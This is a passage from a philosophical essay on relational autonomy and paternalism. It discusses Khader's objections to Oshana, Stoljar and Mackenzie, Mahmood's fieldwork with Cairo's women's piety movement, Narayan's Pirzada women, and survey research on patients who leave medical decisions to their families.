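A defender might also say that better conditions make the trait easier to acquire. If the firm stopped caring about Lydia's hair, she could find out how much she cares about it herself. Khader finds this highly plausible, but it implies that the conditions only help to produce autonomy, and that some people could reflect well without them. The account would then be causally relational, and the housewife who cannot leave could be as autonomous as the one who can.

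### Three complaints about paternalism

Khader's complaints about paternalism apply to every account of this kind, whether or not anyone treats it as an ideal of character. Her first complaint is unequal protection. People commonly think that autonomy entitles a person to decide about her own life. On Oshana's account, oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, so they would have a weaker claim to decide than their oppressors. The housewife without an exit would have a weaker claim to run her life than her husband has to run his. Lee welcomed a similar conclusion about the man who beats his wife. Khader objects that such a conclusion gives others a reason to trust the wife's testimony and decisions less than her husband's.

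Oshana has replied that social conditions, not a concept of autonomy, diminish oppressed people's autonomy. Khader accepts this. But she thinks that where several conceptions of autonomy are reasonable, we have some discretion over which to adopt, and should consider how people will use the one we choose.

Khader also objects that this view makes coercion easier to justify. The usual argument against forcing people to do something for their own good is that it violates their autonomy, and this argument is weaker if they have little autonomy to violate. If autonomy depends partly on opportunities, coercion could even increase it. A government that made women take off their headscarves at work might claim to be giving them the power to go without them. Some opportunities do depend on coercion, as the opportunity to avoid rubella depends on compulsory vaccination. The political philosopher Clare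 Chambers has argued that a ban on breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation of having large breasts. Oshana herself writes that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

To show that this risk is more than theoretical, Khader quotes the editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy in plural societies, who report that some people infer from relational accounts that they need not respect women's "bad" choices. This shows that people draw the inference, but not how often it influences laws or courts. People also justified overriding women's choices long before philosophers wrote about relational autonomy.

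Khader's remaining objection is that these accounts hide what people lose through reforms meant to help them. Suppose Lydia has grown attached to her beauty routine and agreeable manner and enjoys them. A reform takes them away and gives her new options. If autonomy includes both her ability to live by what she cares about and her range of options, the gain in options can make up for the loss, and a reformer can report that her autonomy has increased. Khader wants reformers to see Lydia's loss because it may help them choose between ways of making the change, though she does not think it should stop the reform.

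Lydia can lose more than a pleasure. She may want both to look after her interests and to act morally, and she may think it admirable not to "sweat the small stuff". At the old firm, her agreeable manner served both aims. Once the people around her admire opposition to sexism, she may have to give up one aim, and she may no longer know what she wants. Meyers, borrowing from psychologists, calls this an identity conflict crisis.

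### Stoljar's freedom to do otherwise

Stoljar had replied in 2014 to an earlier version of the complaint about coercion. By then she was arguing that women need the "freedom to do otherwise" than follow oppressive norms. They must live in conditions where they can go against such norms without loss, but they don't have to. A mother who stays at home can therefore be autonomous if she could take a job without suffering for it. A law forcing her to take one would give her no more freedom than a law keeping her at home.

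Khader thinks this restraint has no good basis. Stoljar, as Khader reads her, begins with an idea of a feminist life and infers that women need the opportunities it requires. But if a woman becomes autonomous by living such a life, it is odd that merely having the chance to live it would be enough. The usual reason not to push her to take that chance is respect for her autonomy, but Stoljar cannot use that reason if the woman's autonomy is in doubt. If Stoljar says instead that opportunities encourage reflection, her account becomes a causal one. Khader concedes that autonomy might require more than one possible course of action, but two would be enough, far fewer than Stoljar wants.

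Stoljar has a better answer if she starts from power, as Oshana does. A woman has power over whether she works only if both working and staying at home are open to her. Forcing her to work would take that power away, so it isn't arbitrary to care more about the opportunity than its use. This answers Khader where the state wants to push one woman into one choice, but not in the breast implant case, where the state removes an option from everyone so that women can refuse it without penalty. Whether or not the state removes the option, some women will be unable to do something without loss.

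The phrase "without loss" also needs a limit. If the woman with the job offer goes abroad, her parents may be hurt and her teacher may think less of her. Departing from the norms of any tradition that people care about will bring losses of this kind. If they counted, hardly anyone with a close family would be autonomous, a conclusion that relational accounts were meant to avoid. Losing custody of her children or being beaten should presumably count, but Stoljar would need a principle for distinguishing such penalties from other people's disappointment. The principle may depend partly on whether others are entitled to impose the loss, since her parents are entitled to their opinion of her but nobody is entitled to beat her.

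In another defence, Stoljar argues that harm, rather than a lack of autonomy, determines when coercion is justified. Oshana sometimes relies in the same way on negative freedom (freedom from interference), and Catriona Mackenzie on rationality. Khader answers that people usually object to coercion because it interferes with living autonomously, and that Stoljar admits harm matters partly because autonomy is valuable. Defenders who use another concept to limit coercion must explain why that concept matters independently of autonomy.

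### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie responds more fully that autonomy has several dimensions, and that rival theorists have each mistaken one of them for the whole. She set this out in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). Penczek counts seven conditions of autonomy in her theory, grouped under self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization, in the Polish study *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* (2024).

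Self-determination means having the freedom and the opportunities to make and carry out important choices. The freedoms include freedom of thought, religion and association, and freedom from violence and manipulation. The opportunities include education, work, health care and family life, and which of them matter to a person depends partly on her idea of a good life. Self-governance requires an identity that is authentically one's own and the skills to live by it. Self-authorization requires that a person hold herself accountable for her reasons, that she have suitable attitudes to herself, such as self-respect, and that others recognize her as entitled to decide. Oshana's account fits under self-determination, Friedman's under self-governance, and Westlund's and Benson's under self-authorization.

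The woman under the Taliban has almost no self-determination, but she may govern herself well by values that are her own. Her self-authorization is mixed, because she may be ready to answer for her life while the men around her refuse to treat her answers as authoritative. Mackenzie can therefore agree with much of what Oshana, Friedman and Westlund say about her. Mackenzie also argues that her scheme does not justify overriding people to give them opportunities, because reformers can identify which dimension is deficient and work on that. This woman needs legal rights, and reformers don't have to change her thinking before they work to secure them.

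Khader grants that Mackenzie now distinguishes opportunities from self-governance, but argues that this is not enough. Suppose a reform gives a woman the right to divorce and to keep her wages, but closes the religious court she trusts to settle her family's affairs. The reform may increase her self-determination while reducing her ability to live by her own values. To say whether it respects her autonomy, Mackenzie has to weigh these dimensions of autonomy against each other or explain why nobody can compare them. She could give self-governance priority, so that nobody may sacrifice it for new opportunities. Khader thinks this would be arbitrary unless self-governance is the real core of autonomy, in which case Mackenzie could drop the other dimensions.

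Khader adds the example of a girl whose school keeps her out of an advanced mathematics class because of sexism. The girl goes to the wrong room by mistake, ends up in the class and takes the course. Khader thinks a theory like Mackenzie's implies, absurdly, that she has exercised her autonomy. According to Penczek, self-determination in Mackenzie's theory concerns a person's social status more than her skills. Mackenzie could therefore reply that the girl's status has not changed, since the school would still send her away if it noticed, and that the theory need not count her luck as an exercise of autonomy.

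The demand for weights is harder to meet, but the priority of self-governance is less arbitrary than Khader suggests. Someone who overrides a woman's decision attacks her self-governance directly, whereas others can usually remedy her lack of legal rights without overriding her. So Mackenzie can give self-governance special weight in deciding whether to interfere, and self-determination more weight in deciding what a society owes its members. This won't settle every case, because some raise both questions. The reform that closes the religious court is one, and women who use that court may disagree about whether they want it closed.

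Khader also asks what we gain by calling opportunities part of autonomy, when we can already say that it is bad to lack them. One answer is that the word "opportunity" leaves out who controls it. A woman on a remote island may have few choices of work because the island is small, and a woman in a city may have equally few because her brother decides which jobs she may take. Only the second woman has someone else directing her working life, and Oshana's account describes that difference well. Khader could reply that "domination" already names it. We would then lose little by reserving "autonomy" for the mental capacities, as long as we still asked who controls a person's opportunities.

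Mackenzie's scheme is also more informative about persons than about their decisions. Penczek argues that to assess particular decisions, it needs at least one more condition, that a decision cohere with the person's practical identity, roughly her sense of who she is and what she stands for. Without it, an adviser may learn from the seven conditions that a client's position is precarious, but not whether the letter she wants to send reflects what she really wants.

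### Whether denying someone's autonomy disrespects her

Christman's charge of silencing and some of Khader's complaints assume that it is bad for people when a theory denies their autonomy. Friedman argues that, between two otherwise equally convincing kinds of account, we should prefer the one that is neutral about content, because a demanding account will lead people to see fewer others as worthy of respect. Daventry examines this argument in detail and rejects it. She mostly discusses substantive accounts, but she also defends Oshana's.

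Daventry starts with a logical difficulty. It would be unfair to deny a person's autonomy if she had it, but critics cannot assume that she does, because that is the point in dispute. Before we know what autonomy is, they have to identify people whom we would disrespect by denying their autonomy. The best candidates are oppressed people who think of themselves as directing their own lives and have real abilities to do so. Even then, Daventry doubts that denying that someone has a good quality is generally disrespectful. A demanding moral theory may imply that most of us act wrongly, and its critics call it implausible, not insulting. Similarly, Frankfurt describes an addict who takes a drug he wishes he did not want, and nobody accuses Frankfurt of disrespecting the addict by calling him unfree.

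Daventry uses a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall to work out what the disrespect might be. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone, such as we might have of a fine tennis player. Recognition respect means giving a person proper weight when we decide how to act. A theory might fail in recognition respect by permitting paternalism, by denying that someone is a moral agent or a person at all, or by burdening her unfairly.

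On paternalism, Daventry distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from actually governing oneself. Having the authority plausibly takes less. A king may have every right to rule while his ministers make all the decisions, and his weakness does not entitle a neighbouring country to take over. Similarly, the woman under the Taliban may be entitled to decide for herself even though the men in her family decide for her. Daventry mentions Suzy Killmister's view that the capacity for autonomy is enough to make someone a political equal. Rocha similarly proposes that we base respect on that capacity. Most philosophers on both sides also base personhood and moral rights on it, so a person who does not exercise the capacity remains a person with full rights.

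Meyers objects that demanding accounts burden women in patriarchal societies, who must find their own ways around injustice or see others downgrade their autonomy. Daventry replies that people who cause oppression or benefit from it have at least as great a duty to restore the autonomy it destroys. She also thinks that oppressed people can have real duties that are unfair, and cites Carol Hay, who argues that women have a duty to resist their own sexual harassment. This reply helps Lydia less. If the partners at her firm have the greater duty, she can fairly expect them to act, but until they do, she still has to decide what to do about her hair.

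Daventry's distinction is a good answer to Christman. It also weakens Khader's charge that defenders of accounts like Oshana's divide autonomy in two merely to escape objections, because in many areas unrelated to feminism we also need to distinguish a right to decide from control over what happens. But Khader also worries about what officials will do when they hear that a group of women lacks autonomy, and officials may not ask which sense of the word the philosopher meant. Daventry shows that confusing the two senses would be a mistake, but people who have power over others sometimes find such mistakes convenient.

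According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar (2024) also argues that merely saying someone is not autonomous does not imply disrespect. In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) defends accounts such as Oshana's against the suspicion that they are especially open to objections about paternalism.

A legal aid lawyer could apply Daventry's distinction. She might tell a client that her husband has far too much power over her money and her children, and explain how a court could reduce it. If the client understood this and still did not want to go to court, the lawyer could follow the client's instructions without changing her own opinion of the marriage.

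## Seclusion, piety and reform: women who act through a tradition

The lawyer's client may have many reasons for staying out of court, and a philosopher who invents her can choose the ones that suit the argument. Herr made a similar complaint about Oshana's contented woman under the Taliban. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, discusses real women, the Pirzada, who belong to a Sufi Muslim community in India. They live in purdah, or partial seclusion at home, and their community expects them to veil in public.

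### What the Pirzada women gain by veiling

The women complain freely about the burqa. It makes them giddy in hot weather, they trip into drains because they cannot see properly, and some joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also know that seclusion has limited their education, their shopping and their visits to relatives, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because they know so little of what happens around them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they recognise too that seclusion makes them dependent on the community's men.

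Many of them nevertheless regard the burqa as part of who they are and would feel worse without it. They think it marks them as modest and as superior to other Muslim women. It is also useful to a woman in a hurry, who can wear it over her old housework clothes. A woman can also tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend instead, and pass him in the street unrecognised. The anthropologist Hanna Papanek, who worked in Pakistan, called the burqa "portable seclusion" (quoted in Eurozine's *The Muslim Woman*). For these women it is a way of going out, though they would not need the disguise if they could go to the cinema openly.

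Narayan uses the women's remarks to challenge two imagined figures that she thinks recur in feminist conversations about women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy" veils because she accepts everything her culture teaches about women. People who imagine the prisoner assume that other women feel exactly as they themselves would, while those who imagine the dupe assume that she has nothing in common with them, not even a sense of humour about her clothes.

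Narayan thinks that many women who comply are "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase that Khader credits to Deniz Kandiyoti. They choose a bundle of things, some wanted and some unwanted, that they lack the power to separate. A Pirzada wife may want her elders' approval, a good name, and her share of the income from a shrine that, as Khader notes, depends on the women's visible purity. She may also wish she had stayed at school. Because she cannot have the approval and the income without the seclusion, she accepts all three. An observer who sees her in a burqa therefore learns very little about what she thinks of any one thing in the bundle.

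The woman with the job offer may also be choosing a bundle. She might want both her parents' good opinion and to work abroad, and her letter of refusal would not show the second wish. An adviser who suspected this could ask whether her parents object to the job itself, to the distance, or to her living alone. If they object only to her living alone, she may be able to take the job and keep their good opinion by lodging with a cousin.

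Narayan adds that people may see their choices more clearly when the pressure on them is blatant. She knew women in India who gave in to strong pressure to accept an arranged marriage, and she thought some of them understood realistically what they were agreeing to and why. Benson's college student, whom nobody orders to do anything, may understand much less about why she spends her money on cosmetics. Narayan's point cannot apply to everyone, because a woman who has fully absorbed her family's expectations may never feel them as pressure. Still, it is a reason not to assume that women in strict communities understand their situation less well than women elsewhere.

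### A low threshold for autonomy

On Narayan's account, a choice is autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult, has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and faces no outright coercion from others. Her choice can be autonomous even if she makes it under considerable social pressure, and even if it is the only option she finds morally acceptable. The Pirzada women easily meet this standard. Oshana, by contrast, denies that women whose circumstances severely constrain them are autonomous.

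Narayan sets the threshold so low because she wants to limit what states may do. Liberal feminists often say we should respect women's choices, but only if the women made them autonomously. If autonomy is hard to achieve, officials can decide that veiled women have not achieved it and that their choices deserve no respect. Narayan thinks forcing women to unveil exposes them to surveillance and terror just as forcing them to veil does. She asks readers to imagine a law against makeup, with police chasing women who wear it and manhandling them while they scrub their faces.

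Narayan also separates autonomy from liberty. A government that bans the veil takes away an option women have now, in the hope of making them more autonomous later. Bill 21 does this to teachers who wear a headscarf. Narayan does not object to the state protecting women from coercion by relatives, or giving women schooling, jobs and legal rights, because these measures increase both liberty and autonomy.

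The main objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, is that a minimal account leaves out how gender norms affect people who are neither impaired nor coerced. Hill's deferential wife would count as autonomous by Narayan's standard, and so might Benson's physician's wife, who can still reason well but no longer trusts herself. This would be a serious fault in a complete theory of self-direction, but it is a merit in a rule about when police may interfere, because arresting the physician's wife would be unlikely to restore her confidence.

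An adviser has no police powers, so the threshold helps him less. It rules out overriding the woman with the job offer unless someone is coercing her, but it does not settle whether he should ask about her wishes or what counts as outright coercion. If her father has threatened to beat her, that plainly counts. It is harder to say whether it is coercion if he would stop speaking to her, or stop paying for her younger brother's school.

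Tradition and self-direction conflict in the Pirzada women's lives, and the women know it. Seclusion has kept them from things they would have liked to learn and places they would have liked to see. Yet they manage their lives shrewdly within it, and they want some things, such as their elders' respect, that they could not get outside it.

### Lessons in the mosques of Cairo

Some women take up a demanding religious life that their families did not hand down to them. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood spent two years, from 1995 to 1997, with a movement of women who met in Cairo's mosques to teach one another Islamic scripture and conduct. *Politics of Piety* (Mahmood, 2005) describes four working women she came to know well. None had grown up in a devout family, and some had to struggle against their relatives to become devout.

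She did fieldwork in six mosques, spent time with teachers and students in their daily lives, recorded some of their conversations, and studied Islamic law and practice for a year with a shaikh from al-Azhar, Cairo's Islamic university. The mosques differed widely. In a prosperous district, a gentle and learned teacher addressed fifty to a hundred women in an air-conditioned room, a few of them in jeans with their hair uncovered. In one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods, women sat on a thinly carpeted concrete floor and interrupted the teacher with opinions they had heard elsewhere. About a third of them covered their faces. Another mosque drew some five hundred women to fiery sermons, and three quarters of them covered their faces.

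The movement began in women's homes in the later 1970s, and by 1995 nearly every neighbourhood in Cairo had lessons. Its members believed that Egyptians had come to treat Islam as abstract beliefs or folklore, with no bearing on how they ate, dressed or did business. The government distrusted them. Mahmood (2001) reports in *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent* that the government required preachers to take a two-year state course, sent employees to record the women's lessons, and suspended two of the most popular teachers.

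### Learning to be shy

One of the virtues the women tried to acquire was modesty or shyness. During a discussion of a Quranic verse in which a woman walks shyly towards Moses, Amal, who was confident and outspoken, explained to her friends how she had come to it. She used to think it was hypocritical to act shyly when she did not feel shy. The verse persuaded her that shyness was a good deed, and that she would have to create it by acting shyly until she felt it. Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil. She said that a woman is embarrassed at first, because people tell her that she looks older and will never find a husband, but she wears it because God commands it, and in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

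Mahmood points out that Amal acts in order to acquire a feeling, which reverses the common assumption that sincerity means acting on feelings one already has. Mahmood connects this with the older, Aristotelian meaning of the Latin word *habitus*, a quality of character that people acquire by practising it until it becomes second nature. The veil is both a means to modesty and a part of it, so a woman who has become modest in this sense continues to wear it.

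Prayer trains people in a similar way, and Henkel (2005) credits Mahmood with showing its part in what he calls "self-shaping". In *The Subject of Freedom* and the chapter that follows it in her book, she considers how a child learns to pray. Her parents make her notice her gestures, glances and thoughts. When she hurries or forgets, they explain why prayer matters and how it differs from her other activities. Mahmood concludes that people cannot hand on a tradition without some reflection, and that scholars are wrong to suppose that Muslims observed their practices unthinkingly until modern times.

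This is a good reason to doubt that people who follow a tradition have not thought about it. But the child is mostly reflecting on whether she is praying properly, and reflection in Gerald Dworkin's sense also includes questioning the reasons for a practice. Amal had done at least some of this questioning, since she once had an objection to acting shyly and found an answer that satisfied her.

### Nadia's patience

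Iman and Nadia, two friends in the movement, were talking on a bus when Iman, who was unmarried and in her late twenties, said that a colleague had proposed to her. He already had a wife, as Islamic law allows. Mahmood knew Nadia as strictly principled and expected her to tell Iman to have nothing more to do with him. Nadia instead advised Iman to have him approach her parents, who could then find out whether he was suitable.

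Nadia later explained that Egyptians treat an unmarried woman as if she had a disease, and blame her when nobody proposes even though everyone knows she has to wait for a man to ask. Nadia had married at thirty-four, and before that she had stopped visiting her relatives to avoid their questions. She also acknowledged that some husbands beat their wives. The movement's members generally advised against marrying a man who already had a wife, because they thought it almost impossible for him to treat two wives equally, as the Quran requires. So Nadia was weighing the hardships of staying single against those of marriage, and Mahmood had a stricter idea than Nadia did of what a pious woman must advise.

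Nadia said that a woman in this position needs *sabr*, the patience to bear difficulty without complaint. Sana, a professional woman who called herself a secular Muslim, agreed about the injustice but thought *sabr* a passive response to it. She relied on self-esteem, which came from being good at her work and made her independent of other people's opinions. Nadia thought people should practise patience because it is right, even in happy times, and that any courage it gave them was a secondary benefit. She also said that believing in fate excuses no one, because God decides whether a person is poor but the person decides whether to steal.

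### Agency without resistance

Feminist scholars of the Middle East had often looked for women's agency in their resistance to men. *The Subject of Freedom* discusses Janice Boddy's study of a healing cult in a northern Sudanese village in which spirits possess women. Boddy saw the cult as a way for women to set limits on domination. Mahmood admires the research but thinks this approach assumes that every woman at some level wants to be free of men's authority. She thinks that when a woman shows no sign of this wish, scholars look for it in her unconscious or in the unintended effects of her actions.

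Mahmood instead defines agency as a capacity for action that particular relations of subordination create and make possible. She compares the women to a pianist who submits to a teacher and to painful hours of practice to play well. The pianist's ability depends on her docility, in the older sense of readiness to learn. Amal likewise gains abilities by obeying a norm, and Mahmood thinks scholars will miss this if they recognise agency only in breaking norms.

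The comparison with the pianist holds only up to a point. A piano teacher's authority usually ends with the lesson, and a pupil can give up the piano without thinking she has disobeyed God. Training in modesty covers much more of a person's life, and it makes stopping harder, since Nama would now feel uncomfortable without her veil. Mahmood accepts that the women's way of life upholds their subordination to God's will, and so in many cases to male authority.

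She also refuses to equate agency with autonomy. In her account of the liberal tradition, a free person acts from her own will rather than from custom, tradition or social coercion. She argues that liberalism ties self-realisation to fulfilling one's own "true will", whereas Amal is trying to bring her will into line with a standard she did not set. Mahmood cites feminists, including Friedman, who had already revised the idea of autonomy to include relationships, but she wants to separate self-realisation from the autonomous will altogether.

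This refusal seems stronger against the older idea of autonomy than against the relational accounts. Frankfurt requires only that a person want to have the desires that move her, and Amal has worked harder at this than most people do. Nama remembers how she came to feel uncomfortable without the veil and shows no resentment of it, which counts in her favour on Christman's test. Nadia answered Mahmood's questions about *sabr* with reasons, distinctions and the example of Job, which is close to what Westlund means by answering for oneself. None of these accounts would require the women to act independently of custom.

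Mahmood could accept all this and still say that autonomy is the wrong thing to look for. Nadia practises patience because she thinks God requires it, and she might be puzzled to be praised for governing herself. Her case is a fair warning against describing people only in terms of what the observer values. But it does not show that they lack autonomy, since a person can have a quality she does not particularly value. Westlund made a similar point about women who are answerable but do not approve of answerability.

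### Mahmood's critics

The best-known criticism of Mahmood's work is political. Bangstad (2011), in *Saba Mahmood and Anthropological Feminism After Virtue*, argues that it falls into relativism because she describes the women's practices without the moral criticism feminists would normally add. He does not reject her whole approach, and says in Dawes's *Interview with Sindre Bangstad on Saba Mahmood* that he too owes much to the anthropological tradition she works in. Rosa Vasilaki objected in 2015 that Mahmood concentrates on what religious practices enable people to do and ignores how they restrict them, although religion is one of the main ways a society reproduces itself.

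Mahmood had answered the first charge ten years before Bangstad's article, because audiences kept asking whether she was endorsing practices that harm women. She replied that showing how a way of life makes sense does not justify it. To judge it well, she argued, people need to know what the women who follow it want, and what turning them into the kind of women feminists have in mind would destroy in them. She also asked why nobody demands that defenders of secularism first denounce the crimes others have committed in its name. Velji's *From Opposition to Creativity* defends her by arguing that feminists who look only for opposition to norms overlook the skills and capacities the women gain.

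The charge of relativism seems overstated. Mahmood says plainly that the rules about veiling rest on inequality between men and women, and she wants a better-informed judgement, which a relativist would have no reason to want. But she admits that she has not worked out how people might pursue gender equality within such a way of life, and she offers no standard for judging it once it is understood.

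Vasilaki's objection is harder to answer. If every unmarried woman bears her relatives' insults patiently, the relatives have little reason to stop. Mahmood replies that neither Nadia nor Sana was in a position to reform Egyptian society, and that *sabr* did not prevent Nadia from trying, just as self-esteem did not enable Sana to. This reply is reasonable for two individuals but less convincing for a movement that, by Mahmood's account, changed how many Egyptians dressed, amused themselves, invested their money and cared for the poor. Its members might have used some of that influence against the rule that only men may propose.

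The women of the Cairo movement could have defended a woman's right to make the first move without leaving their tradition, beginning with the verse from which Amal learned shyness. In Mahmood's telling, the woman who walks shyly towards Moses is on her way to ask him to approach her father for her hand in marriage. Women in Iran have reinterpreted sacred texts to argue for more equal relations with men, as Mahmood notes, but the Cairo movement did not have this aim.

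### Education about genital cutting

Reformers have tried working from inside a culture to oppose genital cutting, the custom of removing all or part of a girl's external genitalia. In a 2000 review of feminist research on the practice, Diana Meyers included operations that Western doctors perform to "correct" ambiguous genitalia, which makes it harder to treat cutting as something only other cultures do.

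Meyers found that many women exercise agency over the practice, whether they go along with it or resist it. She denied that those who resist are always more autonomous. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, she says some women conclude that keeping their community together, or marrying and having children, matters more to them than bodily integrity. Meyers thought we would need far more agreement about values than we have before we could say that such women never choose autonomously. She also thought that value-neutral accounts of autonomy overlook how some settings damage it, while accounts that build in too many values overlook the agency of women who comply.

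Meyers then examined education programmes that had increased women's autonomy by strengthening their introspection, empathy and imagination. Suppose a group of mothers meets to discuss whether to have their daughters cut. One recalls how she felt on the day of her own cutting, which she has never discussed. Another tries to imagine that day as her daughter would experience it. A third, who believes that her religion requires the practice, goes through the relevant teachings with a scholar she trusts, and the group imagines a wedding at which nobody asks whether the bride has been cut. The women are using abilities that she thinks make up autonomy, and they are doing so without anyone condemning their mothers.

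Meyers called the result autonomy within culture. She thought that alienating a woman from her culture could disable the skills reformers hoped to encourage, since a woman who comes to despise everything she grew up with may have nothing left to judge her wants by. This is close to Taylor's view that people work out who they are in a language they share with others. Meyers insisted that her approach neither endorsed genital cutting nor accepted that it must continue.

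The programmes are a practical answer to an adviser who thinks he must choose between strengthening a woman's autonomy and respecting her tradition. They are not neutral, however, since their organisers presumably hoped to end cutting. A mother might take part in every discussion, imagine every alternative and still decide in favour of cutting. If the organisers would say that the programme had failed with her, they were tactfully persuading people rather than promoting autonomy, and ending cutting mattered more to them than her self-direction. They might well be right to put ending cutting first.

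Better skills may not be enough for a mother who changes her mind. If local families all expect a bride to have been cut, a mother who refuses alone may leave her daughter unable to marry. Quebec's families faced a milder version of this problem over English schools. The mothers need to decide together, so it helps that they discuss it in a group.

The practice also differs from veiling because the person who decides is usually not the person who undergoes it. Hopgood, in *Modernity at the Cutting Edge*, writes that it seems at first sight to be a perfect case for paternalism, and points out that it is done to millions of girls before puberty. But a law that stops a mother from having her six-year-old cut is not paternalism towards the mother, because it protects the child, and its supporters can grant that the mother's decision was entirely autonomous. Narayan's threshold does not rule out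 such a law, since it protects adults' choices about their own lives. On Narayan's view, however, the state should be very reluctant to stop an adult who wants the operation for herself.

### What fieldwork can establish

Women who have undergone the same practice do not always agree about it. In February 2007, on a day campaigners dedicated to ending genital cutting, two women who had both been cut in Africa debated in New York whether the practice should end. The American Prospect's *Rights Versus Rites* (2009) reports that about thirty women attended, half of them African immigrants, and that several were shocked to find this question open. Because both speakers had been cut, neither could settle it by appealing to her own experience.

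Ethnographers can refute a generalisation with a single case. Amal, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that women who veil have never thought about why. But we cannot infer from her case how many veiled women resemble her, and women who attend mosque lessons every week are probably more committed than their neighbours.

Researchers also have to decide how far to believe what people tell them. Mahmood describes a survey of veiled university students in Cairo in which most gave piety as their main reason for veiling. The sociologist Sherifa Zuhur concluded that they were really motivated by social and economic benefits. Mahmood objects that scholars too readily treat talk of virtue as a cover for something else. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod similarly came to doubt her own early reading of Bedouin women's poetry as resistance, asking whether scholars were crediting such women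 with a feminist consciousness they did not have.

Yet a student can be pious and also glad that the veil saves her money on clothes. Asking her which is the real reason may not help, particularly if she thinks only one is respectable. A researcher would learn more from what she does when the reasons conflict, for instance when a shop offers her better pay to work with her head uncovered.

Nadia's answers raise a smaller doubt, because she knew that Mahmood came from the United States and may have explained *sabr* more carefully to her than she would have to a cousin. On Westlund's account this hardly matters, since a person can show that she is answerable by answering a stranger. It would matter more if we wanted to know whether, when her relatives were unkind, Nadia still believed everything she had said.

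Friedman and Oshana could agree on every fact about Nadia's marriage and still disagree about whether she is autonomous, because Friedman would look at what she cares about and Oshana at what she has the power to do. Fieldwork is more useful once someone has chosen a test of autonomy. Oshana would want to know whether a wife in Nadia's position can get a divorce and keep her wages. Christman would want to hear how Nama feels about the years she spent training herself to wear the veil. To find out whether Nama could stop wearing it, a researcher would have to look outside the mosques for women who attended the lessons but later took off the veil, and ask them what happened next.

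## Patients who leave medical decisions to their families

A doctor may have only one appointment to find out whether a patient wants her family to decide for her, whereas Mahmood had two years to get to know the women of the Cairo mosques. *Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure* (Cochella and Pedersen, 2003) discusses a typical case from American family practice. A seventy-year-old Greek woman knows that she has pancreatic cancer. A surgeon has since found that it has spread to her liver, but has kept this from her at her family's request. Her relatives want her family doctor to do the same. They say that she would give up hope, and that doctors in Greece handle such news this way. Through a relative who translates, she asks the family doctor whether she should try chemotherapy.

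American doctors would once have sided with the relatives. In a survey published in 1961, 90 per cent of physicians did not tell patients that they had cancer, but by 1979, 97 per cent made it their policy to tell them. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) cites these figures in discussing the principle of patient autonomy, which holds that patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own care. The principle concerns the authority to decide, which Daventry distinguished from actually governing oneself. A patient may use her right to decide about her treatment to put her daughter in charge.

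### Eight hundred older people in Los Angeles

Blackhall and colleagues studied whether attitudes to patient autonomy differed between ethnic groups. They interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four groups. They chose centres in areas with similar social and economic profiles, and recruited equal numbers of men and women. Each interviewer shared the respondent's ethnic background, and all the Mexican American and Korean American respondents chose to answer in their native language.

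The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that has spread to several parts of her body. They asked whether the doctor should tell her about the cancer, and whether he should tell her that she will probably die. They also asked who should mainly decide whether to put her on machines that would briefly prolong her life but might be uncomfortable.

| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient she will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
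|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African Americans | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican Americans | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean Americans | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Fifty-seven per cent of the Korean Americans and 45 per cent of the Mexican Americans thought the family should decide about life support. At least 90 per cent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family the diagnosis and prognosis, but the groups disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

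The researchers also tested whether schooling, income, age, religion or experience of illness explained the answers better than ethnicity. Ethnicity was the strongest predictor on all three questions. People with more schooling were more likely to favour telling the patient, but schooling did not help predict who people thought should decide once the researchers accounted for ethnicity.

Among Mexican Americans, 83 per cent of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60 per cent of the others. But 36 per cent of the first group thought the patient should decide about life support, compared with 42 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Blackhall and colleagues conclude that people in the first group come to share the patient autonomy model. Their figures support this conclusion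 about telling patients the diagnosis, but not about who should decide. A woman may want to know that she is dying so that she can say goodbye, and still want her children to deal with the doctors.

The interviewers asked what a doctor should do for an imaginary patient, and someone who thinks doctors should generally keep the truth from patients may still want to know it about herself. The respondents were also all elderly, lived in one part of California and used senior centres. A later scoping review, *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, still describes Korean Americans' experience of end-of-life care as poorly understood.

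Even if the answers perfectly matched what people want for themselves, a doctor could not rely on ethnicity. A doctor who assumed that no Korean American patient wanted to decide about life support would be wrong about 28 per cent of them, and one who assumed that every European American patient did would be wrong about 35 per cent. Blackhall and colleagues say that they don't expect their results to let doctors predict any one person's attitude, and they recommend asking.

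### Fan's separate principle of family-determination

Blackhall and colleagues treat the family-centred style as something a patient can choose. Respecting that choice, they write, "does not mean abandoning our commitment to individual autonomy". In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, Ruiping Fan (1997) makes the more radical claim that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy have no core content in common. Most bioethicists, he says, think that the principle has a core content which holds everywhere and which each culture interprets in its own way. On Fan's account, the Western principle demands self-determination, assumes that a person's good is subjective, and promotes independence, while the East Asian principle requires family-determination, assumes that the good is objective, and values harmonious dependence.

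These three features support one another. Suppose a father with advanced cancer could have another round of chemotherapy. If what is good for him depends on what he wants, his children can only guess at it, and the doctor should ask him. If some things are good for a dying man whatever he thinks of them, his children may recognize them as well as he does, or better when he is frightened and in pain. And if depending on one's family is valuable in itself, he loses something by insisting on deciding alone.

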